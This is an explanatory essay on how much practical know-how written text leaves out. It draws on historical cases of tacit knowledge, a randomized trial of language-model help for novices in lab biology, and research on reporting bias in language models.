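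The practical value of a text depends on whether it helps someone do something, which has little to do with how many words or bits it contains. A table of random digits carries more bits per token than any cookery book, while a sheet that took a minute to read taught novices to tell male chicks from female ones in pictures. Educating Silicon estimates that a keen reader has heard and read about 150 million words, or 200 million tokens, by the age of 20. Llama 3's training text was 75,000 times as long, yet the 20-year-old may be able to bake, drive and look after a baby.

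A lot of workplace speech would also make little sense in a transcript. An apprentice baker hears "a bit firmer" and "no, like this" while watching someone's hands, and a transcript would not show what "this" was. Other conversations would be worth having in writing, such as the physicists' private talk about which papers to ignore. The calculation gives an idea of how small a sample of human talk the written record is, but not of how much of the rest would help a model.

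### Languages with little or no writing

Ethnologue, whose 2026 edition Our World in Data uses, catalogues more than 7,000 living languages. Most of the world's languages have no written record, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. Fewer than half can therefore have any digital text, and the number with enough to train a model well must be much smaller. Educating Silicon estimates that 45% of Common Crawl is in English.

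Counting words would make the absence of small languages from a corpus look unimportant. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* notes that half of humanity speaks one of about 25 languages, while as little as 0.1% of people speak one of some 3,500 others. That is about 8 million people, or an average of 2,300 per language. If they talk as much as Mehl's participants, their speech adds about 0.1% to the daily total, even though it covers half the world's languages.

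It may still contain much that exists nowhere else. In 2021 the ecologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte analysed 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. They found that more than 75% of the uses were known in only one language. Threatened languages accounted for over 86% of these unique uses in both North America and northwest Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the plant species were under threat, so the knowledge is likely to disappear well before the plants do.

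However, a use known in only one language may still be recorded in text. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) extended the work to every use of native plants across the Amazon basin, drawing 90,536 reports from 700 publications dating from 1504 to 2023. It linked 74% of the uses to a single culture. All of these uses have therefore been written down, although a model's training data may not include an ethnobotanist's field report from the 1970s.

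About half of Amazonia's 400 or so Indigenous groups do not appear in the published reports on useful plants. Five cultures account for 47% of the reports, and Ecuador has almost twice as many as Brazil, a much larger country. Medicinal uses have nearly three times as many reports as food uses. The list of useful species, now 5,796, is twice as long as in earlier reviews and is still growing as botanists do more fieldwork. The work is slow, and Richard Schultes, one of the most productive of these botanists, took five decades to document 999 species.

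Uneven fieldwork probably also inflates the 74%. If two neighbouring peoples treat fevers with the same bark but a botanist has visited only one, the use will look unique to that people. More visits would show that some seemingly unique uses are shared, while adding others that nobody has yet recorded. Not all the reports are knowledge in a strict sense, since the database can include remedies that nobody has shown to work.

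The researchers also estimated how much of the recorded knowledge would disappear if the threatened languages died out, on the pessimistic assumption that knowledge dies with its language. Their estimate was 26%, but it rose to 61% when they counted all the reports with no named language as coming from threatened ones.

Translating these languages would recover only part of what their speakers know. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* found that students who were better at their Indigenous language also knew more about local birds and traditional plant uses. Most of the plant and animal names have no established equivalent in English or in Tok Pisin, a language used across the country. Male students knew the birds better than female students did, probably because they were better hunters. A dictionary could supply the birds' names, but it would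 not be enough to teach someone to find them as a hunter can.

### Private files and paper archives

Other missing know-how is already in writing. Educating Silicon estimates that companies store about 1,200 trillion tokens of email and 650 trillion of instant messages, together about six times the effective stock of public text. Both figures are guesses based on guessed inputs. The email figure assumes that 85% of messages are spam, that a real email has 50 words, and that the average user keeps five years of them. Villalobos and colleagues left such data out of their estimate because of legal obstacles and because the data is split among competing companies.

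Educating Silicon doesn't estimate how much text is in private documents and company memos, on the grounds that the amount is small compared with email. That makes sense for counting tokens, but these documents probably matter more than email as a source of practical knowledge. A firm's 12-page instructions for closing its books may contain more of what a newcomer needs than a year of staff messages about meetings.

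Private computer code amounts to perhaps 20 trillion tokens and public code to less than one trillion, so a model trained on all public code would have learned from about 4% of the total. Language models are nevertheless very good at programming. Public code evidently contains most of the general skill, and private code consists largely of particular programs. The same may not be true of a craft such as pottery, where much of the skill may be in what potters don't share.

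Books are easier to obtain than private files, but many have still not been digitised. Google has scanned about 40 million of the roughly 180 million titles ever published. The largest unauthorised online libraries hold about 31 million, but the overlap between the two collections is unknown. Even public documents such as court records can be hard to obtain. American federal courts put theirs online but charge ten cents a page, so a full copy would cost around a billion dollars. In Germany, about 1% of court decisions are freely available.

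Some of these archives must contain practical detail that appears nowhere on the web, such as engineers' testimony about why a machine failed. Nobody has sampled them to find out how much. A researcher could do this by drawing a few hundred documents at random, picking out the practical instructions and testing whether a model can already produce them. Developers could judge an archive's value far better from the result than from its length in tokens.

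### Answers by domain

The best available answers concern particular kinds of work, and they measure different things.

| Domain | What people have counted or estimated | Why the rest is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency airway surgery | A surgeon who teaches the operation leaves out about 60% of the listed steps | Mostly unsaid; the feel of the incision may be impossible to state |
| Typing | Typists place 15 to 17 letters of 26, but the full layout is in print | Text holds almost no record of the finger movements |
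| Amazonian plant use | The literature omits about half of the Indigenous groups | Speakers tell one another, and nobody has written it down |
| Software | About 4% of code is public | Private |
| Books | Google has scanned about 22% of titles | On paper, or in collections that developers may not use |
| Kneading | Nothing | Partly unsaid, partly impossible to state, and with few records of performance |

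Oral knowledge does not fit neatly into any of the four ways know-how can be missing from text. Amazonian healers regularly explain what they know, but not to anyone who publishes it. In practice, their knowledge is most like a private document, because it is already in words but an outsider needs permission to record it.

Words that exist but are inaccessible are the only part of the gap that can be estimated in tokens. Even excluding speech, they amount to several times the stock of public text. There are also estimates of the share of their knowledge that individual experts leave unsaid. That share falls with good questioning and probably falls further when many people write about the same task, but there is no estimate for a whole corpus. Records of performance range from plentiful in chess to almost absent in most manual trades.

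Nobody has measured how much practical knowledge can't be stated, and no list of stated steps could measure it. The chick-sexing experiment comes closest, because novices who had read the instructions were still less accurate than a working sexer needed to be. Some of that shortfall came from rare types that a longer instruction sheet might have covered, so the shortfall is only an upper limit on what words could not supply, and only for the visual part of the job.

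Calculating a single percentage would require adding together surgical steps, plant remedies and finger movements, and counting things that nobody has yet noticed they know. The result would also depend on how people were interviewed, since the share of steps that surgeons described rose from 44% to 66% with better questions. The percentage would also be a poor guide to what a learner could do. A programmer can become very good without seeing 96% of the world's code, but the builders of the TEA laser had an almost complete design and failed because one lead was too long.

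## What happens when people work from the written record alone?

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he visited them all to interview people there. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

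Cases like this are natural experiments in which some people have only the documents and others also have contact with someone who has done the job. The difference in their results gives some idea of what the documents left out.

### Building a laser from articles

A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet all the other laboratories in the study learned to build one through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

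The articles were a poor test of what text can do, because their authors left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some laboratories treated visitors similarly, answering questions but volunteering nothing. One scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins mentions one later article that did try to instruct its readers, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group trying to build a laser from it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. When Collins published, he did not yet know whether the group had succeeded.

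More candour would not have solved everything, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. A second British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so the written specification was too strict rather than incomplete. Collins estimates that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

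Collins leaves open the possibility that someone could build the laser from publications. He allows that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory followed the Canadians within six months with a more advanced version. He also grants that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well.

### Twenty years of measuring sapphire

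*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much slower case. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because it adds less noise to the signal. The quality factor, Q, measures this ringing. If a crystal vibrates at frequency f and its amplitude halves in time t, then Q = πft/ln 2, or about 4.5ft.

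From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, typical of the small crystals they used, the ringing would take about 37 minutes to halve. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to match these results, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the ringing halves in less than five minutes.

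The method is easy to describe. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and times the decay. But friction in the thread, the clamp or the remaining air also drains energy, so a small mistake produces a believable number that is too low.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He came back the next summer with another piece and worked with them for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of over 100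 million.

Collins identifies five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on in person: things they conceal or have no room to print, details one person doesn't realise the other needs, things that have to be pointed out or demonstrated, habits whose importance nobody has recognised, and abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people use without knowing how. He found the first four in Glasgow but not the fifth, because both groups already shared the language of physics.

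| What Checkhov did | What was in print | Collins's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped for half as long before trial runs, since a rougher vacuum was good enough to learn from | Probably nothing | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Hung the crystal on a very short thread | A diagram that readers could easily take as schematic | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Made tiny changes to the clamp, for days if necessary | That clamping was important | Ostensive |
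| Greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear | That a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

Only some of the Glasgow physicists had the right skin for the last of these, and one notebook entry reads "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

The diagram and the advice about pork fat come from a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985. Two of the four lessons had therefore been in print for 14 years, at least in outline, but readers had no way to tell how much the lessons mattered. A language model trained on the book would not necessarily give the sentence about pork fat more weight than the sentences around it.

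Missing skill accounts for only part of the 20 years. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, or suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. The visits helped partly by convincing the Glasgow group that the result was real and worth more months of failure. Collins thinks a few extra sentences in print could also have helped convince them. He suggests experimenters report how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many attempts a measurement usually takes now. Success was also possible without a visit. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk.

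### Weapons skills

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a country could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons if its designers retired without training successors. Textbook physics would survive, but designers also rely on judgement that they learn from older designers. If design stopped for a generation, the weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and making them again would partly mean reinventing them.

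Much of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is about how long it took to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists then took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument. Britain's copy also took longer than the original.

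Neither comparison isolates the effect of missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, which would have taken years however much advice it had. Britain was delayed even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so its case is poor evidence that people can quickly pass on what documents can't. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a later article on the same question, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

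The United States later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, one of its own weapons materials. This classified material is used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. American plants made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it, because the agency had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

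Only $22 million of this went on fixing production, while $23 million went on developing a substitute material and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby. GAO put most of the blame on management. The new Fogbank plant opened about a year late, almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and the agency had done less work than planned at the pilot plant.

The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for FOGBANK. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted only that retirements had made the work harder. The Center argued that GAO had found mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise.

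The dates suggest that people with thin records, a pilot plant and few of the original staff relearned how to make Fogbank in roughly the time the agency had expected. The agency had allowed two years to perfect the process once the new plant was running. The plant opened in about 2006, and successful production began in the spring of 2008. According to a Los Alamos article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records.

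### Japan's translated manuals

The best evidence in favour of text comes from Meiji Japan (1868–1912). In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) counted the technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

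Japanese translators first needed new vocabulary, because Japanese had no words for much of the new technology. The government produced an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators made new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. They had translated eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 the total was 608. A translator could not stop rivals from paraphrasing his book, and about three quarters of the translators were government employees. This fits the economists' argument that know-how stays unwritten when writing it down doesn't pay.

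To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn from them. They used cosine similarity to compare the wording of each industry's English technical manuals from the mid-19th century with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If a and b list the weight of each word in two texts, the similarity is a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. Textiles scored high and charcoal scored low.

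They then compared these scores with the growth of each industry between 1880 and 1910. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. Over 30 years, the productivity advantage would compound to about 43%.

Two comparisons suggest that the books were part of the cause. Outside Japan, high-scoring industries also grew faster in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, though the difference was smaller than in Japan. On average, they did not grow faster in other regions. In Japan, the pattern appeared only from about 1890, after the technical literature had caught up. Railways and modern banks are less likely explanations, because other poor countries had them too.

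However, the scores measure how useful British technology was to an industry, not which books anyone translated. Anything else that helped Japan absorb British technology could produce the same pattern. The government also sent students abroad and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of training. One purchasing agent had advised bringing back an instructor, whom he called "a live machine", along with the machine itself.

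Hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875, well before manufactured exports took off in the 1880s, which somewhat favours the books as the explanation. But people who had studied under foreigners in 1875 would have been in charge by 1890, so the timing does not settle the question. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to technical writing may have been necessary for industrialisation, but not that it was sufficient.

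The Japanese readers also had better material than the laser builders. *The American Cotton Spinner*, a manual from 1851, covers everything from the dimensions of the mill to the gearing and maintenance of each machine. Its author wanted readers to succeed, and by the 1880s people had been spinning cotton by machine for about a century. Written instructions seem to work much better for a settled technique explained by a willing teacher than for a two-year-old invention whose owners are protecting their lead.

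### Engineers, chemists and business travellers

From 1878 the Japanese government built model cotton-spinning mills, bought British machines and resold them to entrepreneurs at subsidised prices. Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, describes a decade of failure followed by remarkable success. He followed virtually every firm from the beginning and traced its technical choices to the engineers it had hired. Most of the firms and people took part in both phases, so access to machines or manuals probably does not explain the difference. He concludes that the industry needed the right engineers, and enough competition to weed out the incompetent ones.

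Using data from 1893 and 1898, Braguinsky found that mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than mills without one. The better mills may simply have been able to afford engineers. If the engineers did make the difference, some of it came from text, because they had both studied technical manuals at college and practised.

Braguinsky also cites the American dye industry after the First World War. American firms had full access to the descriptions in German patents but could not close the gap with German producers until the chemical company Du Pont recruited leading German chemists. Patent holders, like the Canadian laser builders, have reasons not to explain too much.

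In 2020 Michele Coscia, Frank Neffke and Ricardo Hausmann looked for a similar effect across the world economy, using anonymised data on corporate card spending to map business trips between countries. Visits from a country that was strong in an industry predicted growth of that industry in the country visited, and did so better than trade, foreign investment or migration. The researchers interpret this as know-how travelling with people, and argue that the trips cause some of the growth.

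That may well be right, but people also travel to sell machinery, negotiate investments and open branches, and they tend to go where they expect business to grow. Card records show where a traveller spent money, not what anyone learned. An ideal test would assign trips at random, but no government or company is likely to agree to that.

### What the delays measure

To measure how much text helps with a given skill, a researcher would need to know how long the inventors took with nothing to copy, how long skilled readers take with the documents alone, and how long they take with the documents and a teacher. The difference between the first two times is the value of the text, and the difference between the last two is the value of contact with a teacher. None of these cases provides all three times under similar conditions. For the Soviet bomb, the first two are nearly equal, which would mean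 that Fuchs's detailed description saved almost no time, and that is hard to believe.

Failed attempts are also difficult to interpret. If a laboratory gives up trying to build a laser from the articles after six months, that shows only that six months was not enough. The laser builders could telephone someone who had a working laser, so they had little reason to carry on without help, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to succeed from the articles alone.

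People eventually rebuilt or copied the skills in all the main cases. Fogbank took about two years from the opening of the new plant, the Soviet bomb took four, and the sapphire measurement took up to 20. But somebody badly wanted these skills and was willing to pay for them. These cases leave out craft techniques that nobody has tried to recover, so they probably make recovery look more certain than it is.

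These cases roughly measure the extra time and trial that skilled readers need when they have no teacher. They don't prove that the text was insufficient, since some readers eventually succeeded, though not by reading alone. The Glasgow physicists could already hang a crystal and measure a lower Q, and they could change the thread and try again whenever a measurement was poor. The same book would have been much less useful to someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

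## Does advice from a language model let novices do laboratory work?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves molecular biology. About half of them could ask language models for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The trial provides a much cleaner comparison than the laser and sapphire cases because access to the models was assigned at random.

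### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 participants to an internet group, which could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and YouTube but could not ask anyone a question. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

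The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. To grow human cells, for example, participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks. Participants started with pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were keeping a culture of human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA together (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Before the trial began, the researchers chose success at all three core tasks as their main outcome.

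| Task | Model group | Internet group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

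The ratio is the model group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference. Every interval in the table includes 1.

Only four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The model group did better at four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in cell culture, where its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and the difference was statistically significant.

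Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps.

The main result depended on very few people. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the 14 had also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine. With two more successes, the model group would have been ahead.

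### What the null result rules out

The difference between the groups on the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with any true effect in that range.

This result rules out the effect that most people expected. The researchers had planned for a rise from 19% to 40%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. But the result doesn't rule out a doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%, or a large fall. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people were attempting the work.

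Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The estimate still seems the best available, and it suggests a modest benefit.

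The trial measured how much models help novices beyond what the internet offers, which already includes a lot of text and video. The internet group's results also give some idea of how much a novice can learn without a teacher, though the trial did not measure this. More than half of the group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on seeing when cells look unhealthy. They had eight weeks of practice and could check their results, which readers of a book usually cannot do.

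Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture without a model was much higher than anticipated, but the rate was 55% and their plan had assumed 53%. The internet group did far worse than planned on the other two core tasks. Only 18% managed the cloning, compared with the 58.5% assumed, and 12% managed the virus, compared with 42%. Cell culture seemed to depend most on manual skill, yet more people succeeded at it than at either of the other tasks.

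### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

For cloning, participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together and which method would join them, which they could do at a desk. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so most of the failures seem to have happened at the bench.

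Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

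The 41% probably overestimates how often novices in general would succeed with a good plan, because people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. The other 17 failed even with a workable approach, so lack of bench skill was still a serious obstacle. But about half of those who requested materials would have failed however skilled they were at the bench, often because a model had given them wrong advice.

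Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Such trials are slow to organise. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models during it.

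Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does.

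### Troubleshooting on paper

Models do much better on written questions about laboratory work. The best-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, written and reviewed by specialists. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, on questions from their own specialties. The novices in the trial could also use o3, but it had no clear effect on whether they finished the work.

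The specialists averaged only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a model could outscore nearly all of them and still get many answers wrong. But models have also outperformed experts on other tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models with human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models up to 90% ahead.

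Both results can be true because a written test leaves out much of the work. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice that they look wrong, work out which of the things she did that day might matter, and describe the problem. She then has to judge whether the answer makes sense and carry it out without contaminating the dish. In a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant details, and nobody has to act on the answer.

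A rough calculation suggests that a better answer may help only a little. If noticing, describing, answering, judging and acting each succeed 80% of the time, independently, all five succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A model that always answered correctly would raise this only to 41% (0.8⁴). A good model may also help with the other steps, for example by asking what the cells look like. But Collins's problem of mismatched saliences then arises, because the novice doesn't know what to mention and the model's questions may not bring it out.

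Manual skills may be the quickest part of laboratory work to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, based on their group's own bench experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
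| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the trial fits the first row fairly well. Half of the internet group met the standard for pipetting within about three days, and half of the model group met it within two. If the ranking is right, a model would help most with diagnosis and judgement, which are also the skills closest to what the written tests measure.

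*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could decide what a laboratory should do next. For each of 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories, the agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time. Their answers were scored against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

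A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. They resemble Ryle's bad chess player, who knew the maxims but not when to use them. The score may understate their judgement, though, because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one. Each agent also had only one try at each task.

Published science may prepare models poorly for laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. According to the paper, everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. A model trained on papers has presumably seen many more clean results than a working biologist has.

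### Protocol changes tried at the bench

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could make a routine cloning procedure more efficient. The model proposed changes, researchers tried them, and the model analysed the results and proposed more. Over several rounds it introduced a new mechanism, so it did more than repeat published advice.

This arrangement suits a language model well because efficiency is a number that someone can type into a prompt, and people can use the results of each round to correct the mistakes of the last. The Glasgow physicists made progress with their sapphire in much the same way. But the project tested whether GPT-5's ideas were good, not whether a beginner could have used them.

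AISI has also found that procedures written by models are feasible in a real laboratory. Its internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Their success doesn't by itself show that the model made the difference, since 55% of the people without a model in Hong's trial succeeded at cell culture.

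Working scientists still seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this difference even though researchers use AI a lot.

### Help that can see the bench

Participants in the trial could show a model their experiment only by photographing it, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of images, since people may have uploaded more when their experiments were going badly. A photograph also helps only after the novice has noticed something worth photographing, whereas a model analyzing live video might detect it first.

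Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted an assistant they could talk to while their hands were busy, with diagrams on a wall-mounted screen. It would stay quiet most of the time and interrupt when the scientist was about to make a serious mistake. An assistant watching through a camera would be little help with two other difficulties they described. Several had trouble keeping their hands steady, and one said that "you have to train your muscle memory" for things the eye cannot see.

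LabOS is an early attempt to give scientists live guidance through smart goggles. After one week of training with it, junior scientists carried out a procedure to increase the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, one of the system's developers, judged their results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. Kourosh Darvish, a roboticist at the University of Toronto who was not involved, called the work promising but said the field needs standards for evaluating such systems. Junior scientists start with more skill than the novices in Hong's trial, and they might have done just as well after a week with a human teacher.

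## What do models learn about the senses and the body from text?

A language model trained only on text is trained on many descriptions of cells, dough and animals, but has no sensory contact with them. Whether it can learn about a sensation from text depends on what counts as learning about it. A baker knows facts about dough, such as that it turns smooth and springy with kneading. She also knows how sensations compare, such as that well-kneaded dough feels more like an earlobe than like wet clay. And she can act on what she feels, by pressing the dough and deciding whether to stop kneading. Researchers have mostly tested models on facts and comparisons, because a model can answer questions about both in words.

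### What people leave out

People rarely write down what every reader already knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the resulting mismatch between the world and written descriptions of it "reporting bias". They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006 there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often. Gordon and Van Durme picked these examples to show that the bias exists, and did not measure how widespread it is.

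Their explanation is that writers try to say something new and interesting. Writers mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, but not a man with two legs. They almost never state the most basic knowledge, such as that nobody can grab something out of reach, because everyone learned it by moving around in the world before they could read.

Such knowledge still leaves traces in what people write. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Someone who writes about walking into a barn doesn't mention that barns are bigger than people, but the sentence would make no sense if they weren't. A program that collects only explicit statements will miss all this. A language model may learn it, because the relative size of barns and people helps in predicting the next sentence.

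*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that the language models of the time partly overcame reporting bias. The models estimated the plausibility of common but unmentioned events better than word frequencies in text would. But they overestimated very rare events, by even more than their training text overrepresented them.

People have little reason to mention a banana's colour unless it is unusual, so some smaller models answer that bananas are green. Larger models seem to do better, at least with simple facts. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls.

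### What blind people know about appearance

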